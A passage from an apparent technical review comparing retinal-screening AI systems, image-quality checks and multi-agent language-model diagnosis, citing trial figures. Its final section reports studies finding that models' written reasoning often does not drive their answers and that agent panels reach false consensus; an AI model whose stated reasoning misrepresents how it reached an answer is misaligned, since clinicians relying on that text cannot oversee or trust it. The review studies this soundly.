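The network has no drawings of lesions to learn from, so it learns to mark them indirectly. During training, the system blacks out everything the network has marked and passes the result to a second classifier, which should now classify the eye as healthy. A separate penalty discourages marking too much. Together, these two training goals favour marking the smallest area whose removal leaves no disease for the classifier to detect.

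Quellec and colleagues trained ExplAIn on about 700,000 photographs and tested it on 9,734 eyes from the Paris region. They compared its AUC with that of a set of ordinary networks the same group had published a year earlier.

| Retinopathy | ExplAIn | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Moderate or worse | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| Severe or worse | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Proliferative | 0.995 | 0.997 |

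The differences are small, and neither system is consistently better. Basing the grade on a map evidently reduced performance little, if at all, although the two systems also differed in other respects.

Four of ExplAIn's five lesion types resembled signs that doctors recognize: microaneurysms, bleeds, hard exudates and a group of advanced signs. The fifth collected false alarms. On 143 Indian photographs with hand-drawn lesions, the average precision was only 0.19, which means roughly that most of the pixels ExplAIn marked lay outside the drawn lesions. The score was still about ten times better than those of two similar methods, and scoring single pixels is strict when a lesion is a few pixels wide.

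The maps also do not explain one of the system's best results. ExplAIn detects proliferative disease almost perfectly, yet none of its five types corresponds to new vessels. Quellec and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the "advanced signs" indicate proliferative disease. They also acknowledge that reading each map as one kind of lesion is too simple. The strength and mixture of the maps must carry further information, which resembles the leakage in concept bottlenecks.

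### An interpretable network and its reader study

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects retinopathy without using named lesions. The network divides a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 and scores each patch for evidence of retinopathy. The average score determines the answer. A penalty during training keeps most scores near zero, so only a few patches stand out. The map of scores is part of the calculation, unlike the heatmaps that other methods produce afterwards to explain an ordinary network.

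The patch network can't combine details that lie far apart, which makes it somewhat less accurate. On 6,956 test photographs, its AUC for any retinopathy, including mild disease, was 0.904, compared with 0.935 for ResNet-50, an ordinary network. The confidence intervals don't overlap, although Djoumessi and colleagues describe the two networks as comparable. The patch network's sensitivity was 70.9%, against 76.5% for ResNet-50. On ten outside collections, the patch network had the higher AUC on four and the lower on six. Djoumessi and colleagues expect its explanations to be less useful in advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

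The map was much more reliable than an explanation added afterwards. Ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs, and about 95% of the patches that the network highlighted contained a lesion, compared with 66% for the best heatmap method applied to ResNet-50.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom had co-written the paper, then judged photographs in three tasks with different amounts of help. Each task had 60 photographs, split equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them.

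| Help from the network | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| Its answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| Also the suspicious patches | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the network's answer. Adding the patches raised accuracy on mild disease by another 12 points, but that difference could be due to chance ($p=0.13$). The patches had a clearer effect on speed, saving about 4 seconds per photograph. If all readers did the tasks in the same order, practice may account for part of the time saved.

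With the network's help, the ophthalmologists were about as accurate as the network alone, so the study doesn't show that they often caught its mistakes. When the network was wrong, its help didn't significantly change their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, but each task contained only 15 photographs that the network got wrong, too few to rule out moderate harm. The ophthalmologists also had 4 to 17 years of clinical experience. A nurse or family doctor may find it much harder to judge whether a highlighted patch contains a microaneurysm or a speck of dust.

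## Image checks and operators without specialist training

A nurse who can't tell a microaneurysm from a speck of dust can still clean the lens and retake a poor photograph if she learns of the problem before the patient leaves. Many screening systems therefore begin by checking the quality of the photograph. This stage is a hard gate, but unlike failing the disease gates described earlier, failing it does not count as a healthy result. The operator takes another photograph, and if that fails too, the patient should get a referral.

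### From a poor photograph to a referral

The first step is to score the photograph's quality. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepDR, a system from Shanghai with separate networks for image quality, lesions and grading. A photograph gets up to 10 points for clarity and up to 10 for showing the right part of the retina, and loses up to 10 for artefacts such as dust or stray light. It needs at least 12 points to pass. A photograph that shows most of the lesions (8 points) and includes both the optic disc and the macula (6 points) scores 14 and passes. If an artefact covers a third of it, it loses 6 points and fails.

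Dai and colleagues trained the quality network on 466,247 photographs to judge overall image quality and detect the three kinds of problem. On 200,136 other photographs, its AUC was 0.934 for overall quality, 0.938 for artefacts, 0.920 for clarity and 0.968 for field of view.

The next step is to tell the operator what is wrong, since each problem has a different remedy. The operator can correct a wrong field of view by moving the camera or asking the patient to look elsewhere, while a dark or blurred picture may mean that the pupil is too narrow. IDx-DR's quality stage has separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and the area of retina shown. Within seconds, it reports whether a set of four photographs is good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.

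In the trial that led to IDx-DR's approval in the United States, operators had three attempts to take images of sufficient quality. If all three failed, they gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, waited until each pupil was at least 5 millimetres across or 30 minutes had passed, and had three more attempts. If those also failed, the final output was "insufficient quality".

Each flash narrows the pupil, which limits the number of useful retakes, so Dai and colleagues allowed only one when they tested DeepDR's feedback, without eye drops, on 1,294 people over 65. The system rejected 1,487 of the 5,176 initial photographs, or 28.7%. Of the retakes, 1,065 were good enough, which left 8.2% of the photographs below standard.

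### The same photograph without a check

A single-stage network that can output only retinopathy grades must assign one to every photograph. Its last layer usually produces probabilities that add up to 1 across the grades, so even a photograph of an eyelid gets a grade. Dai and colleagues ran their grading network on the 1,487 rejected photographs and on the retakes, which shows how reliable such grades are.

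| | Rejected photographs | Retakes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy photographs recognized as healthy | 63.3% | 84.5% |
| Diseased photographs wrongly called healthy | 28.2% | 20.2% |
| Sensitivity for mild retinopathy | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| Sensitivity for moderate retinopathy | 91.6% | 79.1% |
| Sensitivity for severe retinopathy | 86.0% | 75.3% |
| Sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy | 76.2% | 90.5% |

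Poor photographs led to more false alarms and more missed disease, except that sensitivity for moderate and severe disease was higher on them. Specificity for these grades was much lower on the poor photographs (75.9% against 90.9% for moderate disease), so the network was probably overgrading blurred pictures and catching some disease by accident. Dai and colleagues write that retakes improved accuracy for every grade. The AUC did improve for every grade, although the change for severe and proliferative disease could be due to chance. However, sensitivity, which determines how many patients with disease are missed, did not improve for every grade.

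Developers can keep a single network from having to grade every image by adding "ungradable" to its possible answers or by withholding the result when no grade has a high probability. The second method offers weak protection if the network makes confident errors, as the screening gate in the fundus cascade often did. A single network could also learn to identify what is wrong with the image. A separate quality check has the practical advantage that developers can test and adjust it without changing the diagnostic stage.

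Whether to refer people with poor photographs depends on how well the network would have read them. Among people with the disease, let $u$ be the share with acceptable photographs, $s$ the sensitivity on those photographs and $s'$ the sensitivity on the others. Then

$$\text{without a check: } us+(1-u)s' \qquad\quad \text{with a check and referral: } us+(1-u)$$

Unlike a disease gate, which can only lower sensitivity, the check can only raise it. However, it also refers some healthy people whom the network would have cleared. If 30 of 100 people with poor photographs have retinopathy, then at the rates in the table, a network without a check would miss about 8 of the 30 and clear about 44 of the 70 healthy people. Referring everyone would find those 8 but send those 44 to a specialist unnecessarily.

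### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) is the reference point for operators without specialist training. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices. Existing staff ran the system. They had to confirm that they had never photographed eyes before, and they received one four-hour session on taking photographs, improving poor ones and submitting them for analysis. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and an OCT scan of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded these images.

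IDx-DR was meant to detect retinopathy that was worse than mild, or swelling of the macula. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The specificity is adjusted because, partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. The software gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people whose images the reading centre could grade.

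The operators needed time and eye drops to reach that share. Only 64.7% of participants had a complete set of acceptable photographs at the first attempt, and two retries brought the total to 76.4%. The other 23.6% needed drops. A practice that screens ten people in a morning can therefore expect two or three to need drops and wait up to half an hour.

A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the lower sensitivity in the trial. The staff's photographs were poorer than a specialist photographer's, the reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina, and the trial took patients as they came instead of selecting them. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company from seeing the results until the end.

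Another 40 people had no completed grading from the reading centre and are missing from all these figures. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%. The accuracy figures therefore leave out 73 people, these 40 and the 33 whose photographs failed. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the people included. Black participants made up 46.6% of those left out and 28.2% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. The published figures don't show how much of this gap came from the software's check and how much from missing gradings.

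### Counting everyone who presents

The 87.2% and 90.7% figures cover people whose photographs passed the check. The reading centre also graded the 33 people whose photographs failed and found that 10 of them had the disease, so all 852 people can be counted. The table uses the raw counts, which differ slightly from the published estimates.

| What happens to the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
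|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored in the count | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 238 |
| Referred | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) | 271 |
| Sent home | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) | 238 |

Ignoring the 33 people, as accuracy figures usually do, overstates specificity by 3 points if the clinic refers them, or sensitivity by 4 points if it sends them home without a follow-up. Reliability as defined at the start of this report, which counts only people whom the system reads correctly, is also 83.2% before any losses in follow-up.

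Referral is the safer choice, and its drawback here is small. About 3 in 10 of the people with failed photographs had the disease, so sending them to a specialist is less efficient than sending people with a positive result, of whom 7 in 10 had it. Abràmoff and colleagues call the 30% comparable to the 24% rate among everyone else, but only 33 people had failed photographs, so the true rate for this group could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

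### The same software in a German hospital

The trial left few patients without a result, but this depended on retakes and eye drops. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used neither when they photographed 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, between 2020 and 2021. The examiners submitted one set of photographs per patient and could not take another if the software rejected it. They got no complete set for 92 patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228. The remaining 555 patients (63.4%) got a result.

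That is almost the same as the 64.7% who succeeded at the first attempt in the American trial. The patients and one of the two cameras were different, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that the gap between 63% and 96% depends more on what happens after a failed photograph than on the software or the country.

Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow retakes because they wanted to imitate a busy practice. They avoided pupil-widening drops because these can cause a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure. They describe this risk as very small, citing an earlier study that found it in two of 6,760 people. For a clinic where a third of patients get no result, the drops look like the better choice.

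The check does not seem to have been too strict. Ophthalmologists looking at the same photographs could grade only 5.1% that the software had rejected, and they rejected 2.8% that it had accepted. The main problem was the condition of the patients' eyes. Among 141 patients with measured pupils, the software could give a result for only 32% of those whose pupils were under 3 millimetres wide. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those with rejected photographs were 61. The software rejected the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients with a cataract that obscured the right retina.

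Patients with disease were also harder to photograph. Half of the 16 patients with recorded macular oedema in the left eye lacked a complete set of photographs, compared with a tenth of all patients. The group is small, and Hunfeld and colleagues looked at each factor separately, so age or cataract may explain part of the difference. But if people with the disease are more likely to fail the image check, figures based only on accepted photographs leave out many of the patients screening is meant to find.

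Results also varied by examiner. One nurse could not get a complete set for 15.8% of her 474 patients, another for only 3.3% of 212. A medical student's share of rejected photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months during the pandemic. The student's percentages come from only 86 patients, but they suggest that a practice needs to screen regularly to maintain its operators' skills, and someone who photographs only a few eyes each month may never improve on the first day's error rate.

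The effect on a clinic is easy to estimate by combining the trial's accuracy on accepted photographs with Karlsburg's share of usable ones. If failed photographs were equally common among healthy and diseased people, the result would be:

| What happens to people without a usable photograph | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored in the count | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Referred | 92.0% | 56.7% |
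| Sent home | 55.4% | 93.3% |

With referral, the clinic would have a higher sensitivity than in the trial, but it would send 55% of its patients to a specialist, compared with 32% in the trial. A check that rejected every photograph would give a sensitivity of 100% and leave specialists to do all the screening. Studies therefore need to report the share of people who get a result alongside sensitivity and specificity.

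Among patients with a result at Karlsburg, IDx-DR detected 94.4% of severe retinopathy with a specificity of 90.5%. Both figures fell when Hunfeld and colleagues included patients without a result. Among patients with a result, the software gave a more severe grade than the ophthalmologists' examination in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%, so it errs towards referral even on photographs it accepts.

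A better camera may reduce the need for drops. According to AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026), one novice with an hour's training got a result for 245 of 256 patients at an Israeli diabetes clinic, without using drops or darkening the room. The figure comes from a press release by AEYE Health, which makes the software. According to the release, researchers at Sheba Medical Center designed and ran the study, and a collaboration between the company and the hospital's innovation arm made it possible. The camera, a Topcon NW500, is a newer model than the NW400 used in the American trial and for some of the Karlsburg patients. Because only one person operated the camera, the study can't separate the effect of the equipment from that person's skill.

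### Testing the next stage on what the check accepts

A quality check also changes the apparent accuracy of the next stage, because developers usually test that stage only on accepted photographs. DeepDR's grading network had an AUC of 0.943 to 0.972, depending on the level of retinopathy. These figures cover only the 178,907 gradable photographs in a test set of 200,136, leaving out 10.6%. They are a fair measure of the grading stage, but not of how the system would perform in a clinic that also has to deal with ungradable photographs.

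The problem is more serious when a study compares two systems. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, a program from the Dutch company Thirona, on 758 patients from diabetes clinics in Poland. The photographs came from a programme that already used IDx-DR, where operators took extra photographs until IDx-DR's check accepted them. The researchers had no access to patients whose photographs never passed the check.

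IDx-DR detected 99.3% of referable retinopathy with a specificity of 69.0%, while RetCAD detected 89.4% with a specificity of 94.8%. The difference seems to come mostly from their thresholds, since each system did better on one measure. IDx-DR reports only categories, so the researchers could not compare the two at the same sensitivity.

IDx-DR excluded 84 patients for poor image quality, and RetCAD excluded 21 of the rest. Grzybowski and colleagues point out that a clinic would probably refer such patients, which would lower specificity. If all 84 were healthy, IDx-DR's specificity would fall from 69.0% to 60.7%. RetCAD never received those 84 patients' photographs, so the comparison could not show whether it would have rejected them too. If it could have analysed many of them, that would have been an advantage. RetCAD's accuracy may also have benefited from IDx-DR's software, which had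 helped the operators take better photographs.

### A warning that does not stop the result

In some systems, the image check is only advisory. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sosale, Aravind and colleagues, 2020) reports the SMART study, which tested a system that runs entirely on a phone attached to a retinal camera. One network assesses the quality of each photograph and prompts the user to repeat a poor one. Two others screen for referable retinopathy, one using a contrast-enhanced version of the photograph, and a simple formula combines their outputs. The system refers the patient if any photograph is positive.

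At a diabetes hospital in Bangalore, a trained technician photographed patients' eyes without using eye drops, retaking poor pictures up to twice. The system detected 93.0% of referable retinopathy, with a specificity of 92.5%. But the researchers had excluded eyes with dense cataracts and enrolled patients until they had 900 with gradable photographs. Retina specialists found the photographs of eight people ungradable. The quality network had flagged six of the eight as poor, but the system still gave each of the six a result.

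Nobody knows whether those six results were right, because the specialists had no diagnosis to compare them with. Sosale and colleagues suggest that a network may find signs of disease in a photograph too poor for a person to read, but say that testing this would take many more ungradable photographs. For now, they advise clinics to refer anyone whose photograph gets a quality warning. That is sensible, but it leaves the decision to an operator who sees both the warning and a reassuring result on the same screen, whereas a hard gate would withhold the result.

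Sosale and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same software, in which health workers photographed 231 people at a community screening camp after giving them eye drops. When the researchers included photographs below the software's minimum quality, specificity fell from 88.4% to 81.9% while sensitivity stayed at 100%, so the poor photographs caused false alarms but no missed disease. DeepDR made both kinds of error on rejected photographs, so a clinic can't assume that poor photographs will cause only false alarms.

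### When the operator also reads the photograph

In places with few ophthalmologists, the person who takes the photograph may also have to grade it. Dai and colleagues tested whether DeepDR's lesion network could help. Trained primary healthcare workers from community health centres graded photographs with and without the lesions highlighted.

With highlighting, the workers' sensitivity for mild retinopathy rose from 58.9% to 68.4%, and for moderate retinopathy from 58.3% to 68.0%. For severe disease it rose only from 82.7% to 84.3%, but specificity improved from 87.3% to 93.5%. Specificity did not fall for any grade, so the workers were not simply calling more eyes diseased. Djoumessi and colleagues' study of six ophthalmologists included no users of this kind.

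Even with lesions highlighted, the workers missed almost a third of mild cases. DeepDR's grading network alone detected 88.8% of mild cases on its main test set, but its specificity was lower (83.9%, against the workers' 90.7%). Highlighting lesions makes a non-specialist better at reading photographs, but not as good as a specialist. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing disease might do better to act on the network's grade.

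### Eight systems on English screening photographs

The largest independent test of retinopathy software shows how differently commercial products treat poor photographs. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight systems on photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, The Lancet Digital Health, November 2025). No developer had trained on these photographs or had access to the human grades. The screening programme widens every patient's pupils before photography, and human graders found only 5,622 visits ungradable, or 2.8% of those with complete records.

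The software would sort visits before human grading, sending photographs with a positive result to a human grader and removing those with a negative result from the queue. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a result as positive if the software found disease, classified the photographs as impossible to assess or failed for technical reasons. *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, an earlier English study of 30,000 patients by Heydon, Egan and colleagues, also grouped technical failures with positive results.

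The paper gives each system's sensitivity twice, once for referable retinopathy alone and once with ungradable visits also counted as cases the software should flag. Readers can use the difference to calculate how many ungradable visits each system flagged.

| System | Sensitivity without ungradable visits | Sensitivity with them | Ungradable visits flagged | Visits without referable disease flagged |
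|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% | 39.8% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% | 69.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% | 60.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% | 44.0% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% | 25.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% | 24.6% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% | 13.5% |

MONA would have removed about 3,600 visits from the queue even though trained graders could not assess the photographs. Some of those eyes were surely healthy, but nobody could have told which ones from the photographs. The English programme requires its human graders to detect more than 85% of referable retinopathy. Two of the eight systems do not meet this standard when ungradable visits are excluded, and five do not when they are included.

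Except for EyeArt, the systems that flagged more ungradable visits also flagged more people without referable disease. NEC may therefore have flagged so many ungradable visits more because it tends to flag visits in general than because it checks image quality well. EyeArt flagged nearly all the ungradable visits but fewer people without referable disease than NEC, Eyecheckup or DRISTi, which suggests that it recognizes poor photographs.

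Including ungradable visits lowered sensitivity most among older people. MONA's sensitivity fell from 76.2% to 59.1% among those aged 75 or over, and from 90.2% to 87.4% among those under 30. Detection was much better for the most dangerous disease. All eight systems detected at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy and 96.7% of the stage before it. Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina.

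Companies tend to quote the higher figure. Remidio, which makes the camera used in the SMART study, announced a sensitivity of 87%, according to *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy* in The New Indian Express. That is the study's main result for the AI system, but it excludes ungradable visits. Sensitivity is 80.3% when they are included.

The evaluation can't show whether single-stage or multi-stage systems cope better with poor photographs, because its methods section names the eight products but doesn't explain how their networks work. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, and the makers of IDx-DR, RetCAD and RetinaLyze were among those that did not take part. In none of the trials and field studies described here did the same operators use both a single-stage and a multi-stage version of one tool, which would be the most direct test.

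Rudnicka and colleagues also tested an extra step that needs no AI and little training. They counted a visit as positive if the patient's eyesight was 6/12 or worse on an eye chart, regardless of the software's result. The lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from about 84% to 87%, but the smallest share of visits that any system would have sent to human graders also rose, from 23% to 35%. They call this increase slight, but it would considerably reduce the work saved by the systems that had saved the most. Poor eyesight has many causes besides retinopathy, so the eye chart test finds some patients whom the photograph misses, but also many who only need new glasses.

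## Diagnosis by one language model or several in sequence

Language models, which take in and produce text, can make diagnoses from written patient histories. As with image systems, developers build these systems with either one model or several in sequence. A clinic can spot a blurred photograph and take another, but it may not notice when a history leaves out the decisive symptom, because the history can still read as smoothly as a complete one.

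In the single-stage design, one model receives the patient's history and gives a diagnosis, perhaps after writing out some reasoning. In the multi-stage design, the system calls a model several times in sequence. One call might question the patient and another list possible diagnoses. Later calls choose tests, look for flaws in the leading diagnosis and settle on a final one. Developers call a model with its own role and instructions an "agent". The agents in a system often share one underlying model and differ only in their instructions. They pass each other ordinary text, so a clinician can read every intermediate output.

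Several agents can outperform one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=89.6\%$$

of cases. If they always fail on the same patients, it is right in only 80%. Agents that share a model and work from the same history probably share many of its blind spots, so the real gain should lie somewhere in between.

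### Same model, more computing

A fair comparison would give both designs the same model and the same amount of computing, which researchers usually measure in tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in and produces. If a panel of agents uses ten times as many tokens as a single call, it should be compared with self-consistency, in which the same model answers ten times and the most common answer is used. The comparisons below use the same model for both designs, but none of them fully equalizes the amount of computing.

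*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared six multi-agent systems with the same models working alone. The 2,400 test cases came from six collections of medical questions, some with images. The multi-agent systems scored higher than the single model for some combinations of model and question set, but lower for many others, especially where the single model was already strong. Multi-agent consultation on medical exam questions can also take nearly 50 times as long as a single answer, often for a marginal improvement, according to *ConfAgents* (2025).

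*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) comes closest to comparing methods by computing budget, because it reports how many tokens each used on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. A single agent used 1,908 tokens per clinical note. A method that adds a model as judge used 17,249, about nine times as many, and scored higher. The paper's own system, which chooses specialists to suit each case, had the best F1 score of all the methods and used fewer tokens than most of the other multi-agent systems. Going from one agent to three mainly improved precision, the share of proposed diagnoses that were correct. The paper concludes that how a system uses its tokens matters more than how many it uses, since repeated answers to one prompt are largely redundant. This is evidence against the view that agents help only by using more computing, but it would be stronger if every method had received the same budget.

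The instructions can matter as much as the number of agents. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models could recognize headaches caused by another condition, a task that family doctors face. The most favourable comparison gives these F1 scores:

| Model | One model, simple prompt | Several agents, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
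| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.474 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.557 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.558 | 0.603 |
| Qwen 30B | 0.542 | 0.605 |

The designs compared in this table also differ in their prompts. When both designs used the simple prompt, only the largest model did better with agents. When both used the detailed prompt, every model did better with agents, but the detailed prompt did not help a model working alone. Perhaps a model follows long instructions less well in a single call than when they are divided among several agents. Adding agents is therefore likely to help less when a developer has no detailed clinical instructions.

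### Agreement without checking

To examine how the agents reached their answers, Zhu and colleagues also ran a language model as an automated auditor alongside 14,400 cases. In 98.4% of the cases, it found agents repeating their initial views instead of returning to the evidence. In 28.8%, the final decision gave weight to an agent's assigned role rather than its evidence, and in 5.1% an incorrect consensus overruled a correct minority. Unsupported statements about the facts or the image appeared in 16.6% of cases and often survived into later rounds.

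The auditor was too strict. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked and found 6 missed failures among 200 cases it had passed, so the highest of these rates are probably overestimates. Even so, a clinician who sees five agents agree should not treat this as five independent opinions. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating a unanimous answer as a hypothesis for a person to check.

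### MAI-DxO

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, and evaluates it on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Earlier evaluations on such cases gave a model all the information at once.

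A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has access to the full case and provides a finding only when it is requested. If the published case lacks a result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a scale written by physicians. The total cost is the price of each test at a large US health system plus $300 per visit.

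MAI-DxO is a single model that plays the roles of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and this list is a soft hand-off to the others because it includes probabilities. The second picks tests that would distinguish between those diagnoses, and the third looks for evidence against the leading one. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. They then agree on the next action. In the results below, all the AI systems use OpenAI's o3 model.

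| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved 249 cases and o3 alone solved 239, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels gave a significant gain but used much more computing, so the natural comparison would be with several runs of o3 alone that vote on a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues consider the computing irrelevant because it costs about 15 cents per case, while the tests cost thousands of dollars. A hospital may well agree, but it is still unclear whether the roles or the extra computing produced the gain.

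The panel helped weaker models more. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with significant gains for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that strong models gain less from agents, and suggests that the panel's advantage may shrink as models improve.

For o3, the panel's clearest benefit was a 40% lower cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 raised an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But the standard prompt told o3 to request enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while the panel had a member whose only role was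 to save money. Instructing a single o3 to limit costs might have closed part of the gap.

The comparison with physicians also favours the system. All 21 were generalists, and the test barred them from using search engines or other reference sources and from referring patients to specialists, which they would do in practice. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Bias in the marking is a weaker objection. The marking model was also o3, but physicians who re-marked 112 diagnoses disagreed with it on only five, and in four of those it had been too strict. Overfitting is also a weaker objection, because the results held on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had kept aside until the design was final.

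### Five agents that screen for cognitive impairment

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, used agents to write better instructions. Their system searches the notes from ordinary medical visits for signs of cognitive impairment, such as a family's worries about a patient's memory, and flags patients who may need formal testing. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group's own account, describes five agents that use Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

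A "specialist" agent gives a yes-or-no answer for each patient. One "improver" analyzes the cases it missed, another analyzes its false alarms, and two summarizers turn their suggestions into a new prompt for the specialist. The loop repeats until the results reach a target or stop improving. The specialist's errors can be identified only on patient notes with known answers, so the improvers can't work on a new patient. The decision for a new patient therefore seems to come from the specialist alone, which would make the finished screen a single-stage system tuned by a multi-agent process.

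HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) compares the agents with prompts that human experts had refined. The agents had a higher F1 on the notes used for tuning (0.93 against 0.87) but a lower one on independent notes (0.74 against 0.81). The agents' sensitivity fell from 91% on the tuning set, where half the patients were impaired, to 62% on the independent set. According to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, a third of the patients in the independent set were impaired and specificity was 98%.

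The developers attribute the fall in sensitivity to the change in prevalence, but lower prevalence does not by itself change a fixed system's sensitivity. The impaired patients in the second set may have had subtler signs in their notes. The agents had also tuned the prompt on the first set, so the 91% figure was probably too high.

Among 100 patients like those in the independent set, the system would find about 20 of the 33 with impairment and wrongly flag one patient without it. CLAI states that clinicians can trust a positive result, and at this prevalence about 94% of positive results are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to 62% if only 5% of patients were impaired.

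An expert who reviewed 16 of the missed cases agreed with the system on 7. If those 16 were all the misses, correcting the labels would raise sensitivity to about 74%. But the expert reviewed only disagreements, and so could not find cases where the system and the original reviewers had made the same mistake.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

The system's developers present the agents' text as a safeguard. In TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, first author Jiazi Tian says the team can see exactly what each agent is "thinking", so the results are not a black box. Tian's claim is true only if the agents' text determines the system's answer.

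The design of the system can guarantee part of this. If an agent receives only another agent's summary, that summary is its only information about the case, as the tissue map was for the Moorfields classifier. If the agent also receives the original notes, it can ignore the summary, as HierarchiRetina's grading network ignored its lesion maps. Within a single call, nothing ensures that the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

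*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers cannot easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies. In one non-medical example, a model answered "no" when asked whether one place was further south than another, and "no" again when the places were swapped. It gave a plausible argument each time, once claiming that "south of" has no meaning between continents. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on such tests but were still not fully faithful.

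A more direct test is to remove or change a step in the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Afolabi and colleagues did this with medical questions. When they removed steps one at a time, only about 10% of the steps affected the answer, and removing a step improved the predictions about as often as it harmed them. This suggests that much of the text justified an answer the model would have given anyway. The study was small and used only multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than a real consultation.

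Removing single steps can also underestimate how much the reasoning matters. If two steps mention the same abnormal blood test, deleting either one changes nothing, although deleting both might. Changing a step can instead overestimate how much the reasoning matters. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that medical models that work with images may defer to whatever text they receive, so a changed answer may reflect this deference rather than any role the reasoning normally plays.

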